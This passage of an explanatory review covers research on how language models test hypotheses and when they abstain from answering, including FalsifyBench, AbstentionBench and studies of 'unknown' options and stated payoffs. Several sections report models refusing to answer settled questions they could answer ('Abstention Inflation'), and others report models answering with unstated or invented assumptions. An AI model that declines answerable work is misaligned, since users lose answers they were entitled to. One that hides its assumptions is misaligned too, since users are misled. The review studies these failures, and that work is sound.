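The prompt roughly doubled the ratio, but only the smallest model gained much. The researchers attribute the larger models' limited gains to the easier task, which leaves less room for a better strategy to help. The limited gains also fit the idea that the prompt works partly by helping models come up with new rules, which is unnecessary when the rules are already listed.

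### Training the habit into a model

The researchers also tested whether models could learn the behaviour and keep it without the special prompt. They recorded the reasoning and tests that models produced under Think-in-Opposites, then fine-tuned models to produce the same turns when given only the ordinary prompt. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own recordings, rose from 41% to 64%, about the same as it had reached with the special prompt. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, rose from 21% to 35%, a gain just short of statistical significance.

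Training Qwen3-8B on recordings of the larger model using the Think-in-Opposites prompt raised its score to 59%. Training it on recordings of the larger model using the ordinary prompt raised its score to 44%, so more than half of the gain to 59% came from imitating a stronger model and the rest from the prompt.

The trained models then played the Blicket game, which psychologists designed to study causal reasoning in children. The player places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on and by what rule, for instance that two particular objects must both be present. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77%, still short of the 86% it reached with a version of Think-in-Opposites written for the game. The 8B models improved by six points at most, which could be chance.

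The pattern reversed on competition mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, the 8B model trained on its own recordings solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% before training. The 32B model gained little. The benefit again depended on outside information, in this case being told that each failed answer was wrong.

### FalsifyBench

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses a version of the puzzle in which the first guess is usually too narrow. The model sees three items from a small category and has to find a larger category that contains it. If the items are a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye, the small category is "sense organ" and the answer is "body part". The model has 20 turns and can use each one to test three new items or to guess. A wrong guess only uses up a turn, so the model can delay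 committing to an answer, but it gets no credit for declining to answer.

GPT-5.2-Chat solved the sense-organ game in seven turns. While its guess was that the items related to sensory perception, it tested heart, kidney and lung. All three fit the rule, which refuted the guess and pointed to body parts in general.

Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% and GPT-OSS-120B 68%, while the best model without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests but 66% to 82% of the tests by models without a reasoning trace. Models with a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). A statistical model fitted to all 1,200 games predicts success in about 88% of games with no positive tests and about 10% of games with only positive tests.

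These figures are a good measure of how much negative tests matter when guesses are too narrow, which the task's design made nearly always the case. For almost every model, the guess was a narrower category than the answer on more than half of the testing turns. Bertolazzi and colleagues do not claim that negative tests are better everywhere. The figures also compare games in which the models chose their own tests, so they can't show how many more games a given model would solve if a prompt changed its tests. *Failing to Falsify* did change the prompt, so its smaller effects are better evidence on that question.

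Many failures had little to do with the choice of tests. In one game, the rule was "artifact" and the starting examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. GPT-5.2-Chat established that gears and springs fitted the rule while rocks and trees did not. It came close with "man-made components of engineered systems". It then guessed that the words contain the letter "o", claiming that "chair", "car" and "computer" all do, though only "computer" does. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed rules about spelling, syllables or similar features in 92% of the games it lost. It could have rejected many of them by checking them against the evidence it already had.

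### Answering from fixed examples

A prompt that suggests a better test is useful to a model that can run one, but the examples in a few-shot prompt are fixed. If a user gives 2→4 and asks about 3, the model can't find out what 5 maps to, and the user may want an immediate answer. The model can still look for a second rule that fits 2→4. If it finds x+2 as well as doubling, it has grounds to abstain, because the two rules give 5 and 6 for an input of 3. Neither Think-in-Opposites nor Dual-Goal was designed for this, and there appears to be no direct test of either prompt on a model that has only fixed examples and must either answer or abstain.

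The first guesses in *Failing to Falsify* come closest to showing whether models abstain. Before any test, the model has seen only one triple, which fits at least four rules. Each triple appears with four different hidden rules, so no guessing strategy can average more than 25% accuracy, and the sensible reply is that the triple doesn't determine the rule. The models had to name a rule anyway, and neither prompt made their first guesses more accurate. The results don't show whether the prompts made the models less sure of those guesses.

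Two other experiments each cover half of the necessary test. *HERO'S JOURNEY* includes a prompt for fixed demonstrations that tells the model to propose several rules, check each one against every demonstration and choose the best supported. This is close to building a small version space, but the last step requires a choice even if two rules fit every demonstration. Xu and Guan score abstention on fixed evidence in SILICA, but they list the possible rules and do not try either prompt.

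Some indirect evidence suggests that looking for faults lowers overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents estimate whether completed programming work was correct. Telling them to search for bugs first reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The Claude model also became better at telling good work from bad, with AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.64. The GPT model stayed at about 0.55, so its better calibration would do little to help it choose which answers to withhold. The agents also took nearly twice as many steps when searching for bugs, so they may have gathered more evidence as well as thought harder about what they had.

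In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and stated their chance of winning. Their confidence normally rose by 10 to 11 percentage points during a debate. When the prompt also told them to consider why the opponent could win, their confidence rose by only three points, from 67% to 70%. The added instruction slowed the growth of overconfidence, but the models were still overconfident, since only one side can win and their average should have been 50%.

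The same advice could easily make a model abstain too often when the examples are fixed. Any set of examples has a rival rule that fits it, as the bent rules built from 2x show, and a model that searches hard enough will always find one. A fair test would therefore compare both the decision signal and the false certainty rate with and without each prompt.

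## Prompts that offer or encourage abstention

Suppose a tester tries two new prompts on a model that rarely abstains. Some test questions are open, meaning the evidence doesn't determine their answers, and the rest are settled.

| Prompt | Abstains on open questions | Abstains on settled questions | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| New prompt A | 60% | 55% | 0.05 |
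| New prompt B | 60% | 10% | 0.50 |

Both new prompts cut the false certainty rate from 90% to 40%, but Prompt B helped the model distinguish open questions from settled ones much more than Prompt A did. With Prompt A, the model declines settled questions almost as often as open ones. The decision signal, which is the gap between the two abstention rates, stays at 0.05 with Prompt A and rises to 0.50 with Prompt B.

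Researchers have tried three main prompt changes: adding "unknown" to the possible replies, telling the model to check whether the question can be settled, and stating rewards and penalties. The experiments below use ranked preferences, logic problems, factual questions and word problems with a missing number, and none requires a model to infer a rule from few-shot examples. The nearest results on inferring patterns come from Ishikawa and colleagues' number series, where letting models answer "random" prevented many invented patterns but made o4-mini dismiss nearly regular series. In SILICA, rewording the prompt changed how often models answered but hardly changed which questions they answered.

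### Rankings that leave a choice open

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave models lists of preferences and asked questions about them. They call a question determined if the stated preferences entail or refute an answer, and undetermined otherwise. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the question of whether they prefer A to C is determined.

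Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and salad, and has to choose between two meals, pizza with salad or sushi with burgers. The ranking doesn't determine the choice, because it gives the order of the dishes but not the size of the differences. If the four dishes are worth 10, 6, 5 and 0 points, sushi with burgers wins by 11 to 10. If pizza is worth 20, pizza with salad wins by 20 to 11. Both sets of values fit the ranking, much as doubling and squaring both fit 2→4. The ranking would determine a choice between pizza with burgers and sushi with salad, because pizza ranks above sushi and burgers rank above salad.

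Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, usually with 30 questions of each type. The models almost always got the determined choices right. On the undetermined ones, no model abstained more than 20% of the time. They nearly always picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when the alternative was a bundle of more than 20 other items, and they seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. Accepting the answers that did so would have raised no model's score by more than 17 points.

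Incomplete lists led to other assumptions. If a list ranks only 30 of 50 items and the question asks for the 40th choice, the right reply is that the list doesn't go that far. Gemini sometimes added the missing items in alphabetical order and answered from the longer list, or treated the question as containing a typing error. With lists of up to 200 items and a prompt that asked for the answer "if known", Gemini abstained in 0% of cases for one type of lookup question and 23% for another, while GPT-5.2 abstained in every case for both types.

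### Where an "unknown" option helped

Adding an option to abstain worked most clearly in a task that gave the model up to 150 separate comparisons among 100 items and asked which of two items someone preferred. The answer is determined only if a chain of comparisons links the two items. One prompt let the model reply freely, and the other was multiple choice, with "not enough information" as an option. The table covers the prompts with 150 comparisons, where the linked pairs were nine steps apart. Its last column assumes that every failure on a linked pair was an abstention, which is roughly how Hosseini and colleagues describe those failures.

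| Model | Abstained on unlinked pairs | Right on linked pairs | Approximate decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0.50 → 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 33% | 0.00 → 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 23% → 10% | 0.23 → 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 100% | 17% → 10% | 0.14 → 0.10 |

The option fixed Gemini's problem with no drawback. Claude had been comparing how many other items each of the two beat or lost to. With the option it stopped doing this, but it also lost two-thirds of its right answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS had shown little false certainty to begin with, because they tended to stop searching early and declare that no chain existed. With the option, all four models would have scored perfectly on a test with only unlinked pairs.

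On the bundles, the same sort of option had very little effect, and three of the four models ignored it. Hosseini and colleagues also tried cautions and worked examples there, so offering an option can be compared directly with giving an instruction. The general caution told the model not to assume that preferences always entail an answer, and the specific one named the kind of gap to look for. Each cell gives the share of determined questions the model got right, then the share of undetermined ones on which it abstained. The model answered at least as many determined questions as it got right, so the sum of the two shares minus 1 is a lower bound on the decision signal.

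| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | Signal at least | GPT-OSS-120B | Signal at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% / 0% | 0.00 | 100% / 0% | 0.00 |
| "Not enough information" option | 97% / 0% | −0.03 | 83% / 37% | 0.20 |
| General caution | 43% / 80% | 0.23 | 73% / 63% | 0.36 |
| Specific caution | 73% / 27% | 0.00 | 27% / 93% | 0.20 |
| Worked examples | 93% / 10% | 0.03 | 97% / 83% | 0.80 |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting replaces one error with another. That is nearly right for GPT-5.2, since the general caution helped somewhat but also made it lose more than half of its correct answers. The conclusion is too pessimistic for GPT-OSS, which with worked examples lost only 3 points on determined questions and gained 83 on undetermined ones.

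The worked examples, which ended in "cannot be determined", helped only when a question lacked information in the same way the examples did. On questions about an item missing from a list, Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS abstained 83% to 97% of the time after examples of missing items, but never after examples about bundles. The examples were themselves ambiguous few-shot prompts. Those about bundles fit both "abstain when neither bundle is clearly better" and "abstain whenever the information is insufficient", and the three models behaved as though they had learned the narrower rule.

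Letting the models write code didn't help with the bundles either. They wrote their assumption into the program, and every answer on the undetermined bundles was wrong.

Models can also use an option to abstain when a problem is too hard for them. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to pair the members of two groups so that no two people who were not paired with each other would both like each other at least as much as their own partners. Some sets of preferences make this impossible, and the prompt let the model return an empty answer for those. With ten people in each group, GPT-5.2 solved 87% of the solvable cases and identified about two-thirds of the impossible ones. With thirty in each group, it identified 97% of the impossible cases but failed to return a valid pairing for 93% of the solvable ones. The task tested whether models recognise that no answer exists, rather than that several rules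 fit, but a model that finds few-shot examples difficult could use an "unknown" option in the same way.

### Abstention Inflation

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that adding an option such as "Unknown" makes models decline questions they can answer, an effect they call Abstention Inflation. In an updated version of the study, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems from two datasets. Each problem listed premises and a conclusion, and the premises proved half of the conclusions true and half false. The models answered once with only "True" and "False" available and once with "Unknown" added. Ling and colleagues also tested 600 problems whose premises neither proved nor disproved the conclusion.

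| Reply | Settled, no "Unknown" | Settled, with "Unknown" | Open, with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 79% | 60% | |
| Wrong answer | 21% | 6% | 15% |
| "Unknown" | | 35% | 85% |

The option to abstain lowered accuracy on the settled problems by 19.8 points on average, which is a serious loss. But it also made it possible to answer the open problems correctly, raising accuracy on them by 85 points and the decision signal from zero to about 0.51. If every mistake counts equally, the option produces more correct replies overall when open problems make up more than about 19% of the total.

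The more interesting evidence comes from the settled problems that the models declined. Ling and colleagues reran these without "Unknown", and the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. They infer that the abstentions were a bias and not an inability. Their own appendix allows a more exact estimate. If a model knows the answer to a share α of these problems and guesses the rest, then

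α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66,

so α is about 0.32. On this estimate the models knew the answer to roughly a third of the problems they declined and had no idea about the rest.

Whether declining was a mistake depends on the stakes. With a 66% chance of being right, a model should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but if the penalty is twice the reward, abstaining is very slightly better. The averages also cover very different cases. GPT-5.4-nano declined 69% of the problems in the harder dataset, which Ling and colleagues present as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty as the cause. When they forced it to answer those problems, it got 52.5% right, hardly better than a coin toss, so most of that abstention looks sensible.

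Moving "Unknown" to a different place among the options changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points, and replacing it with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. The presence of an extra option therefore matters far more than its wording or position. One model wrote "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." Ling and colleagues take such answers as a sign that models imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But a person who couldn't decide between true and false might well read an unexplained third option the same way, so the results do not show that the model had no doubts to express.

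The effect nearly vanished on four-option questions about science, medicine and general knowledge, where adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Giving the logic problems lettered options made little difference, so the layout is not the cause. Both logic datasets normally include "Unknown" as a third label, and models may have learned to associate it with such problems. In the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) raised the abstention rate on settled problems, but the increase largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

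### Asking a model to judge the question

An added option leaves the model to decide when to use it. A prompt can also make the model consider whether the question has one answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how models respond when asked to judge whether a question has one answer and when asked to answer it. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. The ten models were fairly old, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5.

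When the prompt asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the prompt contained only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of ambiguous questions. Models asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

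Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity better than their answers suggest. That is probably true to some degree, but the flagging rates overstate this ability because most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. For example, a model that flags 70% of ambiguous questions and 60% of clear ones has a gap of only 10 points. Asking whether a question is ambiguous also hints that it might be, so the judging prompt does more than test what the model can detect. If a system asked for this judgment first and abstained whenever the model said "ambiguous", it would also abstain on the clear questions that the model mislabelled.

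### Instructions in the system prompt

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that described situations in which a model should not answer. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, with questions involving unknown facts, false premises, matters of opinion and missing details. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight.

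The instruction made both ordinary models and models trained to reason abstain more often, without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. In the opening example, with equal numbers of open and settled questions, the original prompt has a precision of 10/15, or 67%. Prompt A lowers it to 52% and prompt B raises it to 86%. An instruction that only made models more hesitant would therefore have lowered precision noticeably, unless the test contained few settled questions.

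More detailed figures come from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, who ran AbstentionBench with and without an explicit instruction to abstain when appropriate. They report precision, the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained (recall), and its overall abstention rate. Those are enough to work out how often it declined answerable questions:

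overall abstention rate × (1 − precision) ÷ share of questions that are answerable.

The published figures imply that about 53% of the questions were answerable.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Decision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base model | 39% → 60% | 4% → 9% | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3-14B after maths training | 45% → 50% | 3% → 4% | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Olmo-3 32B after maths examples | 51% → 56% | 5% → 6% | 0.46 → 0.50 |

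The instruction worked much like prompt B for the Qwen base model, which gained 21 points on unanswerable questions and lost about 5 on answerable ones. After training on maths, which included reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers, the same model gained only 5 points from the instruction. The training seems to have made the model less responsive to being told to abstain. It did not simply make the model answer more, since the trained model abstained slightly more often than the base model without the instruction.

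Kirichenko and colleagues found a more direct harm from training models to reason. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average, even on the maths and science questions where reasoning training normally helps. Allowing s1.1 a longer reasoning trace generally made its answers more accurate but its abstention worse. The traces often contained expressions of uncertainty, but the model still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may not hold today. In SILICA, by contrast, a trace helped a large model.

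Training can instead improve abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for reaching the right decision and for stopping soon after first mentioning that information was missing. If a reasoning trace has n sentences and sentence k is the first to mention the gap, the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n. A model that mentions the gap in sentence 5 and correctly abstains after sentence 20 gets 0.625, while one that does so right after sentence 5 gets 1. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the traces 44% shorter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Rewarding only right decisions also improved abstention, with a similar loss of accuracy, so the extra term mainly shortened the traces. Li and colleagues trained models to judge which of two reasoning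 traces was more trustworthy. For Qwen3-14B, this raised a combined score of precision and recall on AbstentionBench by 5.6 points over ordinary maths training.

### Stated rewards and penalties

A prompt can also tell the model how each kind of reply will be scored. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked the model for its confidence and added five general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The questions came mainly from PopQA, which tests obscure facts. Every question had one verifiable answer, so the experiment covers cases where the model lacks knowledge, not cases where more than one answer fits.

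The earlier threshold for answering, c/(g + c), assumes that abstaining earns nothing. If abstaining earns s, a model that gains g for a right answer and loses c for a wrong one should answer when its chance p of being right satisfies

p > (c + s)/(g + c).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 1.4/2, or 70%.

To see whether the models abstained on the right questions, Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after every abstention. They could then calculate the share of wrong guesses that a model had withheld minus the share of right guesses it had withheld. This difference works like a decision signal, with "would have been wrong" in place of "undetermined". For GPT-5 mini it was 0.44 with the full prompt, 0.38 without the principles, 0.33 without the payoffs, and 0.30 without the request for confidence. Removing the request for confidence also reduced the share of questions the model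 answered from 56% to 25%.

A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain did worse, and its effect varied widely across models. Under that instruction, Llama-3-8B answered 0.2% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70%. A tougher baseline ignores the model's own choice to abstain and withholds its least confident answers until the same number remain. Zong and colleagues report that their prompt beat this baseline by 28.7% on average. Most of that gain comes from Llama, which scored 0.28 with the baseline and 0.49 with the prompt. Gemini gained less, and GPT-5 mini did slightly better with the baseline (0.48) than with the prompt (0.44).

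The models did not use the payoffs to calculate whether to answer. Zong and colleagues set individual payoffs to extreme values and recorded how GPT-5 mini responded. The second column gives the confidence above which answering would maximise the model's expected score.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Should answer above | Right answers given | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 90% | 48% |
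| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 94% | 40% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 91% | 47% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 68% | 78% |

A penalty of 100 points should have stopped nearly all the answers, but it changed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues also found that penalties had almost no effect on exam questions. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much bigger effect, but the model was still far from the best response. When abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the model should never have answered, yet it still gave two-thirds of the answers it had right. The point values seem to work as a hint that abstaining is welcome. Someone who wants a particular error rate would do better to measure how the model behaves under a given prompt than to calculate which point values should produce that rate.

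The effect of payoffs in a few-shot prompt would also depend on whether the model finds more than one rule that fits the examples. If it finds only doubling in 2→4, it will assign nearly all probability to 6 for the input 3, and no reasonable confidence threshold will make it abstain. Prompts such as Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal might help it find other rules.

### When the benchmark is wrong about abstaining

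Many of these scores come from benchmarks that count abstention as the only correct reply, even though the prompt asks for an answer. Someone who gives a friend's ranking of dishes and asks which of two meals the friend would prefer probably wants a pick, and the meal with the friend's favourite dish is a reasonable guess. A model that picks that meal may still understand that the ranking doesn't settle the question.

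When Tsvilodub and colleagues gave people some of the same unanswerable questions as the models, those who answered had often also made a specific assumption. For example, someone asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name their own country's. Labeling the question "unanswerable" counts that answer as a failure, although in conversation it is usually what the speaker wanted.

The benchmarks also define abstention differently. Suppose a model tells the dog's owner that the dose depends on weight, and that a 10 kg dog would need 50 mg. Kirichenko and colleagues' definition includes replies with caveats and partial answers, so this reply could count as correct. Hosseini and colleagues' main scoring rejects any reply that commits to an answer, even if it states the assumption behind it. Accepting an answer that states its assumption is surely the better rule, since the user can then see what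 to correct.

In one of Hosseini and colleagues' tasks, the answer scored as correct is doubtful. They asked models how many people prefer one item to another when some people's ranked lists were incomplete. Models often counted people who had ranked the first item but left out the second, which the researchers call unwarranted. But the researchers had made the incomplete lists by cutting off the lower end of full rankings, and their matching tasks follow the usual convention that unranked items are unacceptable. Under that convention, counting these people is correct, and with 50-item lists Gemini's score would rise from 10% to about 80% and GPT-5.2's from 40% to about 50%.

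The objection does not explain all the results. When the bundle questions offered "not enough information" as a choice, a model could abstain without disobeying the prompt, but three of the four models still ignored that choice. The objection also does not apply to Ling and colleagues' open logic problems, because "Unknown" was a permitted answer and the premises did not determine any other.

The layout of a few-shot prompt that shows 2→4 and then 3→ implies that the model should give a number, and a user who means doubling will be happy with 6. A tester can count that reply as false certainty only if the model was told that it may abstain and which rules are possible. Otherwise the score partly measures whether the model guessed that the tester wanted something other than the next output.
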